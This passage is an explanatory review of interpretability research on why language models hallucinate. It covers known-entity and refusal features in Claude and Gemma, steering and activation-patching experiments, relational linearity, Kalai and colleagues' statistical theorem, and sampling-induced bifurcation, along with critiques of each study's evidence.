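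The two kinds of error also differ in other ways, shown here as averages over the three models:

| | Retrieval failures | Selection failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association of the subject with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of random disturbances that left the error in place | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the prediction (higher means less certain) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

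Yu and colleagues computed the associations from the input embeddings. In both columns the wrong answer has the stronger association, so it has an advantage before the first layer. In selection failures, the subject is strongly linked to both answers, and the upper layers would have to overcome the stronger link to the wrong one.

The disturbances were random noise added to the subject's embedding. In more than half of the selection failures, this noise made the model favour the right answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model was only one step away from that answer. Another explanation is that the noise blurred the name and weakened its link to the wrong answer. The last row contradicts their text, which describes the models as less certain in retrieval failures.

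Yu and colleagues then used patching to move single outputs between the noisy runs that favoured the right answer and the normal runs. Lower-layer MLPs had the most effect on retrieval failures, and upper-layer attention had the most effect on selection failures. This supports the distinction for short factual prompts in models now several generations old, but it doesn't settle which kind of failure replaced Ganor with Musk. The Ganor prompt also differs from theirs in going from a description to a name rather than from a name to an attribute.

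### Relations that supply an answer for any subject

Models often answer questions about subjects that don't exist, even though there is nothing to retrieve. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 3,000 made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. The right response was always to decline. One model answered "United States" when asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, and it placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

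Some relations drew far more such answers than others. Lu and colleagues suspected that this depends on how simply a model represents the relation. For each relation, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and fitted one linear formula that turns the state for the subject, s, into an estimate of the state for the answer, o:

ô = W s + b

They then scored the formula on pairs they had held back:

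Δcos = average of [ cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o) ]

A high score means one formula works for nearly all subjects. Locating a landmark scored 0.94, while naming a company's chief executive scored 0.62. Across the 15 relations, this score correlated with the share of made-up subjects that got an answer, with coefficients from 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model.

This could happen because the formula produces an output for any input, including a name the model has never seen. For a subject whose state is exactly average, a formula fitted this way returns the average of the answers it was fitted on. For an unfamiliar landmark, it would then return something near the middle of the region for countries, where the model is probably more likely to give a common answer. Without such a formula, the model would need information about the particular company, and it would be more likely to decline. Models also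 have features that mark a name as known or unknown, and these affect whether they decline.

Lu and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and it leaves other explanations open. Relations with high scores often have a few very common answers, such as countries, which are easy to guess however the model represents them. The researchers' controls suggest that linearity adds something beyond this, but don't fully separate the two effects. With only fifteen relations, a correlation of 0.58 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.84. The instruction to answer "with a single short phrase" may also have discouraged refusals, although it applied to all relations alike.

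For real subjects, the models were also more accurate on the more linear relations when they did answer. Their wrong answers on these relations were more often of the right type, such as a real company for the maker of a product. On less linear relations, they more often invented a person who doesn't exist. The shortcut that makes a relation easy to learn may therefore also make its errors look plausible.

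### Buttons that are not on the page

A model can follow a frequent pattern instead of the prompt even when the prompt lists every permitted answer. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent, a language model that carries out tasks on websites by choosing actions such as clicking or typing. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live sites, gave it a list of the actions available on each page and told it to choose only from that list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. On a used-car dealer's site, for example, the model tried to type into a search field that wasn't among the options.

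The researchers used the logit lens at the point where the model names the page element. In the failures, layers 21–27 of the 28 settled on words such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese for "search", which the last layers turned into English. This suggests that the model settled on the idea of searching before it settled on a word for it. In the successful cases, the same layers settled on elements that were on the page.

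Nearly every large website has a search function, so frequency in the training data is a natural explanation for the error. But Aghzal and colleagues did not measure that frequency, and the error may equally come from how the model uses a long list.

The wrong word becomes readable in the late layers, but the error starts earlier. A linear classifier applied to layer 18 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted invented actions with an AUC of 80%. Shifting the model's state along the direction from a similar classifier, at the point where the model starts to name the element, corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invented. Per 1,000 actions, about 49 of the 326 invented ones would remain, and about 47 valid ones would become invented. The direction also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the format of the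 action list, so it did not represent invention in general.

Attempts to find the responsible components, as Yu and colleagues had done, were less successful. The best combination of stronger attention and weaker MLPs in layers 22–24 corrected only 8.9% of the failures. Patching showed that the action list mattered, but it did not show which of the list's properties led the model to "Search". Retrieving and selecting may be cleanly separate only for short questions about single facts.

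### Errors from error-free text

A model's training can lead to false answers in three ways. The training text can contain falsehoods, which the model repeats. The text can be true but lopsided, with far more about Musk than about Ganor. The training objective can also cause errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that it would do so even if every sentence in the training data were true.

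They begin by turning the model into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and its test is an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

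A model that generates only true statements must also be able to tell true statements from false ones. When even the best classifier does no better than chance, and so is wrong half the time, nearly all of the model's statements are false.

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the probability those statements have in the training distribution. Training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities for those statements would reduce the loss. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and do badly on the training objective.

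Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Suppose the training data contains ten birthday statements, all true. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are about people mentioned only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements about people mentioned only once, here 2/10, to estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the training data. A model that gives dates as often as that source does will give them for these people too, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate will be about 20%.

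The facts seen once are only an indicator here. The model may well have memorised those two birthdays, and the errors concern people who do not appear in its training data.

Ten statements are far too few for the exact theorem. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, it guarantees with 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. The 20% error rate in Kalai and colleagues' example therefore applies to very large datasets.

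The theorem covers base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". They think errors survive later training because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

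"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

Dai and colleagues object that analyses of this kind leave the internal mechanism unexplained. This is a fair objection to the argument's scope, but it doesn't affect its validity. Kalai and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about transformers, so their result cannot locate an error in any layer. It also cannot predict which false answer will appear. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, three attempts gave three different wrong dates. In Sun and colleagues' terms, no date was strongly associated with the name, so the answer depended on the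 random draw. The Ganor prompt was strongly associated with one wrong name, "Musk", so repeated draws would mostly return it.

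## An invented paper title: a familiar name and a missing fact

When DeepSeek-V3 gave false birthdays for Kalai, it failed to produce the correct date and answered anyway, although chat models often decline in such cases. Lindsey and colleagues studied this second failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude apologised and said it could not confidently name a paper.

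### Declining by default

To find out what makes Claude decline to answer, the researchers used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. They first entered "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, without the formatting that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. Claude continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game, which is reasonable because such sentences in training text usually go on to name a sport. When they asked in chat format which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

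They then traced which features led to the first token of the apology. Sport features promoted the names of sports, but a group the researchers call "can't answer" features promoted the apology and outweighed the sport features. In other texts, the "can't answer" features activate where an assistant corrects the premise of a question or says it lacks information.

Features that respond to almost any text in chat format directly activate the "can't answer" features, so every reply starts with some bias towards declining. "Unknown name" features increase this bias. The separate tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activated the "unknown name" features, which suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

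When asked about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive.

In the Karpathy prompt, several of the same known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they too suppressed the features that lead to an apology. In the Batson prompt, none of the known-answer features was active. A familiar name is usually a fair sign that the model has facts about the person, but answering this question required one particular fact.

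Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't fit Karpathy well, because Lindsey and colleagues think Claude used information about his field to choose a deep-learning paper. They also don't report checking whether the fact was missing. Claude may have stored the title of one of Karpathy's papers but chosen a more famous title instead, as in the selection failures Yu and colleagues described.

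### Turning the features up and down

To test this account, the researchers changed the features in Claude itself.

| Question | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
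| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unknown-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate known-answer features | A made-up answer, with an effect that grows with the strength of the change |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | False answer | Strongly suppress known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually a refusal |

The same features could therefore make Claude answer falsely about Batson, where it had refused, and decline to give its false answer about Karpathy. This is good evidence that the features affect whether Claude answers.

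Activating the unknown-name features for Jordan should also have caused a refusal if the account were complete. The known-answer features were still active and may have kept suppressing the apology, but Lindsey and colleagues did not establish this. They also had to make most changes much stronger than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. Their published cases are ones where the method worked, and only one of the false answers arose without an intervention, so we don't know what share of Claude's false answers arise this way.

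### Separate pathways for the form and the content of an answer

The sports question also helps explain why a guess reads as fluently as a correct answer. In the Jordan prompt, two pathways promoted "basketball". One ran from features for Jordan to features for basketball, and the other from the word "sport" in the question to features that promote names of sports in general.

An invented example shows what happens when the first pathway contributes nothing. Suppose the next token can only be one of five sports or the start of an apology. The general pathway adds 3 to the logit of every sport. For Jordan, the specific pathway adds another 4 to basketball. The "can't answer" features add 6 to the apology unless known-answer features suppress them.

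| Prompt | Logit of basketball | Logit of each other sport | Logit of the apology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 7 | 3 | 0 | Basketball, 93% |
| Batkin | 3 | 3 | 6 | Apology, 80% |
| Batkin, with known-answer features activated | 3 | 3 | 0 | Some sport, 99%, but each only 20% |

With the known-answer features activated, the model is almost certain to name a sport, but no sport is favoured over the others. In a real model, small and irrelevant differences would put one sport slightly ahead, and software that always picks the most likely token would then pick that sport every time. This may be why Anthropic could get Claude to say "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess.

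The first token of the reply largely determines whether a model answers or declines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the highest logit among tokens that typically start a refusal from the highest logit among all other tokens. The sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

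Claude's reply about Karpathy began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", which any title can complete but a refusal can't. A famous title probably had the same advantage that "Musk" had over "Ganor". Lindsey and colleagues did not trace how Claude chose the title, so the parallel with the sports question is an inference.

### Directions for known and unknown names in Gemma

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in open models. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They then scored every SAE feature at the last token of the name:

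s = f_known − f_unknown

Here f is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. A feature that activates on every known name and no unknown one scores 1. To find features that work for all four kinds of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

The best known-entity feature activated on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the best unknown-entity feature activated on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". So a typing error in a famous name can be enough to activate the unknown-entity feature.

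The Karpathy error is consistent with the definition of "known". An entity can count as known if the model gets two facts about it right, even if it gets the next one wrong, so a known-entity feature may be active when the model lacks the fact that the question requires.

Next, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it by adding a feature's direction to its residual stream. With the unknown-entity direction added, the model refused to answer almost every time. With the known-entity direction, it refused slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, it refused much less often. Similar but smaller effects appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

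The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training. The model had evidently already learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, and chat training seems to have connected this distinction to declining to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the known-entity and unknown-entity directions affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In Gemma 2 2B, some heads in the upper layers copy attributes from the last token of a name to the position where the model produces its answer. Two of them, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

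Lindsey and colleagues' graphs could not have shown this effect because their attention patterns were fixed. If Claude works the same way, a familiar name could cause an error both by weakening Claude's tendency to decline to answer and by strengthening the copying of whatever the model associates with the name, such as deep learning in Karpathy's case.

The directions had much less effect when the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this preference only slightly.

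Another kind of feature is closer to what the Karpathy question would need. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that a chat model had answered, correctly or incorrectly, and examined the model's internal state just before the reply. One feature in Gemma 2B separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 73%. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire.

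### Natural and forced values

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector about twice as long as the state. A vector that large may affect later layers in ways that never occur in normal use, so Che and Li (2026) tested the same two features of Gemma 2 2B at the values those features have on ordinary questions, in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*.

The published results initially replicated. The features separated known from unknown names, with AUCs of 87% and 75%, and steering raised the share of questions about unknown entities that went unanswered from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature at a single token to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it above that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

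They also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. In one test, which they call installation, they copied the feature's value from the unknown entity into the question about the known one, to see whether the model would start to decline. Their measure is

ρ = (rise in refusals after the copy) / (difference in refusals between the two kinds of question)

In the reverse test, called removal, they copied the known entity's value into the question about the unknown one and measured how much the difference shrank. They ran both tests on the SAE features and on a cruder alternative, the difference between the average states for known and unknown names.

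| What they exchanged | Effect of installation | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The single-feature effects are very small in absolute terms. Across 148 pairs of questions, the model declined 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones, so 12% of that difference is a net change of five answers. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

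The average difference had a much larger effect, so the distinction does affect whether Gemma and Llama decline, but no single SAE feature captures it. In Llama, inserting the average difference was nearly enough to produce the refusals, but removing it hardly reduced them. Other components may carry the same information and compensate for its removal.

Another of their tests is close to the Karpathy problem because it changes only the name in the question. Gemma answered correctly 11 percentage points more often when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The feature may therefore accompany the knowledge without helping the model retrieve it.

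Che and Li's objection also applies to Claude, since Lindsey and colleagues needed strong interventions too. Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features, which may carry more of the distinction than a single feature. Even so, their experiments do not show that the known-answer features alone, at their modest strength in the Karpathy prompt, were enough to prevent a refusal.

### Unknown names that fail to stop the answer

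Other replications also found that models distinguish known from unknown names, but researchers have had trouble using this to prevent false answers. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the features in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger model. The best feature was again in the middle layers and separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 81%. Steering with it did not make the model decline in the right cases.

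Switching off 200 features at once clearly made the answers worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and right ones fell from 8% to 0%. The model was an odd choice for testing knowledge, since it got only 8% of questions about "known" entities right before any intervention. The result is therefore better evidence of the intervention's danger than of how the model normally decides.

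Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real and invented names, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier separated the invented names from the real ones perfectly, though the length of the name's input embedding alone gave 83% accuracy. One SAE feature activated on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times produced no additional refusals. Adding the average difference between the two groups' activations made the model make up more answers. But Che and Li got more refusals from another feature in the same model, so the outcome depends on the feature, the layer and the strength.

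Galeone and colleagues' headline figure is weaker evidence. It is a cosine of only 0.12 between a direction that detects invented names and one that produces refusals. They built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words, and the word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both lists and "The" negatively in both, while "It" has opposite signs. If the weight vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap could also explain why instruction training left the cosine almost unchanged.

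Nguyen and colleagues studied where in the network the decision to answer or decline goes wrong. They gave models questions that had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of these questions, from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. In their account, components in the earlier layers build up a preference for answering, and later components push towards declining, often too weakly to reverse that preference.

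This differs from Claude, where declining is the default and familiarity has to suppress it. The models and questions are different, so both accounts could be right. But Nguyen and colleagues' labels for the components are open to doubt. They trained a set of switches to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, and called a component "abstention-promoting" if the training kept it switched off. A component that pushed towards declining only when a question was unanswerable would help widen that gap, so the training would keep it on and the procedure would mislabel it "commitment-promoting".

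## One sampled token that separates a true continuation from a false one

Whether a model answers or declines largely depends on its first token, which the software usually draws at random from the model's probabilities. That draw can also decide whether an answer is true or false. A researcher ran the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers. All 20 runs had the same internal states until the first draw, but three continued with Naypyidaw, the capital, and 17 with Yangon, the former capital.

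### The draw as a source of noise

The researcher used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. Because temperature divides the logits, odds of 17 to 3 at 0.7 correspond at a temperature of 1 to

(17/3)^0.7 ≈ 3.4

If these were the only two candidates, the model gave Yangon a probability of about 77% and Naypyidaw 23%. At a temperature of 0, it would output Yangon every time. For the capital of Kazakhstan, 13 runs were right and 4 were wrong, so a temperature of 0 would probably have removed the errors. Removing the random draw makes an answer repeatable, but it improves accuracy only if the correct candidate was ahead.

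Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0. Rounding is one reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the hardware and the workload. In reasoning models the two most likely tokens are often almost tied, so rounding can determine which one is chosen, much as a random draw would.

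### Twenty continuations of the same prompt

The Myanmar prompt was one of 61. The researcher sorted each continuation into true, false or neither by searching it for particular strings of text. For 27 prompts, both true and false continuations appeared at least twice, which the researcher calls bifurcation. The published counts give these totals:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Prompts that split | True | False | Neither |
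|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 14 | 4 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| False premises | 14 | 12 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
| Invented things | 22 | 8 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Common misconceptions | 3 | 1 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Facts that take two steps | 4 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

Only a few of the 27 prompts resemble the Myanmar case. Twenty start from a false premise or ask about something invented, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics. A true continuation of these has to contradict the prompt or avoid its error. That is harder to detect with a string search than the name of a capital.

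For 25 of the split prompts, the researcher compared the next-token probabilities in a true run, P, with those in a false run, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ_i P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. It was zero before the first token, and in 23 of the 25 cases the runs diverged immediately after that token.

Both results are expected. The first value has to be zero because the runs share a prompt. After the first draw their inputs differ, so their predictions should differ too. If one run has written the first piece of "Naypyidaw" and another the first piece of "Yangon", the model now gives high probability to the rest of the name in each run. Two true continuations that began with different words would also diverge at once, so comparing such pairs would show how much of the jump is related to truth. The jump also comes early partly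 because many of the prompts stop exactly where the answer belongs. But in the published example for a prompt that begins "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", the true and false continuations both start with "it" and separate only at a later word.

A better measure is how the choice of a token changes the final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, estimated this for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took one response and went through it token by token. At each position they substituted every sufficiently likely alternative, generated a batch of continuations from it and recorded their final answers. The chance of answer a at position t is then

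o_t(a) = Σ_w P(w) × P(a | w)

where P(w) is the probability of token w at that position and P(a | w) is the weighted share of continuations from w that end in a.

In one response to a trivia question, the right answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until token 34, when the distribution collapsed to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found many such "forking tokens" across seven tasks, and some were punctuation marks or spaces. A decisive token can come well into a response and need not be part of a name or a fact. Because they measured final answers, their result also shows that most continuations kept the new answer, which a difference in next-token probabilities cannot show.

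### Swapping states between a true run and a false run

The researcher next used activation patching to swap states between true and false runs of the same prompt. Each patch replaced the state at an early generated token in one layer, with 24 trials for each layer and direction.

| Direction of the patch | Best layer | Average of all 28 layers | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False state into a true run (corruption) | 87.5% | 68% | 54% |
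| True state into a false run (correction) | 33.3% | 16% | 4% |

Resampling without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and random patches gave one 12.5% of the time. The researcher concluded that a false continuation is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The evidence for correction is weak. Correction averages 16%, which is close to both controls, and the 33.3% is the best of 28 results. If the true rate were 16% in every layer and the layers were independent, at least one would reach 33% about half the time. The best layer differs from the unpatched control with p = 0.025 and from random patches with p = 0.056, but neither p-value is adjusted for having picked the best layer. The researcher describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

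Corruption needs a different control, the rate at which true runs turn false when they continue from the same point without a patch. The reported controls don't include it, and the experiment compares both directions with the same 10.4% and 12.5%. If only 10.4% of unpatched continuations are right, up to 89.6% are false or unclassifiable, so a corruption rate of 87.5% would not be unusual. True runs probably turn false less often than that because they have started well, but we can't say how much less without measuring it.

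The published counts are a rough substitute. Across the 27 split prompts, 55% of ordinary runs were false, 32% true and 13% neither. An average corruption rate of 68% is higher than 55%, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 87.5% and 10.4%. The comparison is inexact because an ordinary run samples a new first token, while a patched run keeps its existing one.

The set-up also guarantees part of the effect. If the patch replaces the whole state at the first generated token, every higher layer at that position computes exactly what it computed in the other run, because the prompt is the same in both. The model therefore draws its second token from the other run's probabilities, while its own first token stays in the text. A run that has started one city's name may continue with the end of another's, which is wrong in either direction of patching. This would favour corruption over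 correction. Patching the last layer, which can do little except change the next token, still corrupted 79% of the true runs.

Even a real asymmetry would have simpler explanations than a valley. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying a clean state into a failing run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted state into a working run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Suppose a right answer requires two components, A and B, to work. Damaging either one spoils the answer, but if both are damaged, repairing A alone achieves nothing. Corruption then looks easier than correction, although no state is pulling the model towards it. If either component alone were sufficient, correction would look easier.

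Patching in both directions was still a good choice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends it as a step towards showing that a model needs a state, not just that the state can change the output.

The researcher then patched as many as four consecutive tokens at layer 20. Correction rose from 12.5% with one token to 33.3% with four, and corruption rose from 58.3% to 75.0%. The researcher inferred that correction requires a sustained intervention, but a single patch at layer 24 had already corrected 33.3%. Some increase is also inevitable, because each additional patch copies in more activations from the other run.

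The one-token results help indicate how noisy the measurements are. A single patch at layer 20 corrected 20.8% of runs and corrupted 87.5% in the earlier test, but corrected 12.5% and corrupted 58.3% in what appears to be the same condition here. With 24 trials, each trial accounts for about four percentage points, and the 29-point drop in corruption is larger than most of the differences between layers.

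### What an attractor would have to do

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby states move towards and return to after a small push. The researcher's closest evidence for such a return comes from a preliminary test in which a direction in the residual stream separated true from false runs with about 80% accuracy. Removing that direction did not stop the false statements, and the signal came back within two or three steps. However, the false words were still in the text, so later positions could have rebuilt the signal just by attending to them.

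Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, state the requirements formally. They define the centre of a basin at layer ℓ, μ_ℓ, as the average state for 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello". A hallucination basin is a region around this centre that meets two conditions. States that enter it must stay inside through the following layers, and states inside it must produce the same output probabilities whatever the prompt. The first condition holds if every layer in a block brings states closer to the centre:

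‖f_ℓ(h) − μ_(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ α ‖h − μ_ℓ‖, with α < 1

Here f_ℓ is what layer ℓ does to a state h. If α were 0.8, ten layers would shrink the distance to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original size. The theorem that such a state is trapped follows directly from assuming that layers shrink the distance this way, so whether real layers do must be measured. Cherukuri and Varshney report that basins separate more clearly for short factual questions than for summaries or common misconceptions, where they often overlap.

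The Myanmar runs don't meet the second condition, since "Yangon" clearly depends on the prompt. The bifurcation experiment did not measure the first condition. Its runs also diverge across tokens, whereas this definition concerns the layers within a single token. A more direct test would push the states of a false run by different amounts and see which states return. Hahami and colleagues tracked recovery in roughly this way, but for added concept vectors rather than false answers.

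A model can also recover quite easily from a false statement in the text. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer. When they forced the model to reply immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and repeated the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, 93.6% of the runs ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

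The two models are about the same size, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. The reasoning model had already written out work that supported the right answer, and it had room to check the inserted claim against it. In the other example, once "Yangon" has been written, nothing in the text supports Naypyidaw. Long answers whose later claims build on the first false one are a third case.

Small Qwen models may be unusual in other ways. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compares how four models process a right and a wrong one-token answer to the same question. The two answers' paths through the layers rotated away from each other in LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B, but not in Qwen2 1.5B, the direct predecessor of the model in the bifurcation experiment.

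### How much the prompt has already settled

Sampling can only pick a token to which the layers have given some probability. The researcher trained a linear predictor to estimate each prompt's share of false continuations from the state at the end of the prompt, before any token is drawn. For held-out prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was already 0.621 at the first layer and was highest at layer 15, at 0.776.

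Most of this correlation comes from the type of prompt. There was no reliable correlation within the prompts about invented things or within those with false premises. Among simple facts it was 0.45, which could be chance with 14 prompts. Guessing each prompt's share from the average of the others in its category, without using the model's states, gives a correlation of about 0.84. The predictor may therefore have learned little more than that the model usually gets questions about invented things wrong.

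Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and used the last layer's state, before the model had generated anything, to predict whether its answer would be wrong. The AUC was 64% for the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B and 84% for the 9-billion-parameter version. The state evidently reflects how hard a question is, but the prediction is far from certain.

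### A right answer that the model does not choose

Yeom and colleagues also asked how often a model that answers wrongly had given the right answer a substantial probability. An answer can begin with several different tokens, so they had to add up the wordings. They took each accepted answer in the dataset and made six variants: the original, a lowercase and a capitalised version, each with and without a space in front. They then collected the first token of every variant in a set S, usually of 12 to 20 tokens, and calculated

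M = Σ_(v in S) P(v | question)

In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three tokens can start an accepted wording, "Saint" with a probability of 0.244, "C" with 0.131 and "St" with 0.115, for a total of 0.49. But the most likely single token is "Mos", at 0.312, which starts a wrong answer. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore gets this question wrong every time. If it samples among these four tokens at a temperature of 1, it starts with an accepted wording 61% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 48%, because it squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which increases the share of the most likely token, "Mos".

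The researchers ran 3,000 short questions through nine chat models and called a wrong answer a commitment failure if M was at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up 16% of the wrong answers in the smallest models, 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The number of these failures also rose, from 401 to 780 in Llama, so the share didn't grow only because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

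The paper's subtitle says that larger models misfire "despite knowing the answer", but most of these cases don't show that the model knew it. In about 80% of them, the model chose a token from S and then went wrong. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the probability of "Adam" counts toward the right answer, although "Adam" may have been the start of "Adam Levine" all along. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity. The stricter cases, in which the first token was wrong, make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

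Some of the other cases may not be errors. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it contained none of the accepted wordings. Of the 1,659 Llama-3.1-70B answers marked wrong, about 500 began with the first two tokens of an accepted wording. Some of these name a different person or place, such as George Washington Carver instead of George Washington in an answer about the agricultural scientist's namesake. Others could be right answers in a form missing from the list, and checking a sample by hand would show how many.

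For longer answers, the evidence conflicts. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer in full sentences and measured M at the word that gives the answer. According to the main text, M averaged 0.77 even when the answer was wrong, but according to an appendix, the model assigned almost no probability to the right answer at any point in these cases. The large share of commitment failures is therefore well supported only for short answers, and it depends on the looser definition.

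### Scattered wordings or a stronger rival

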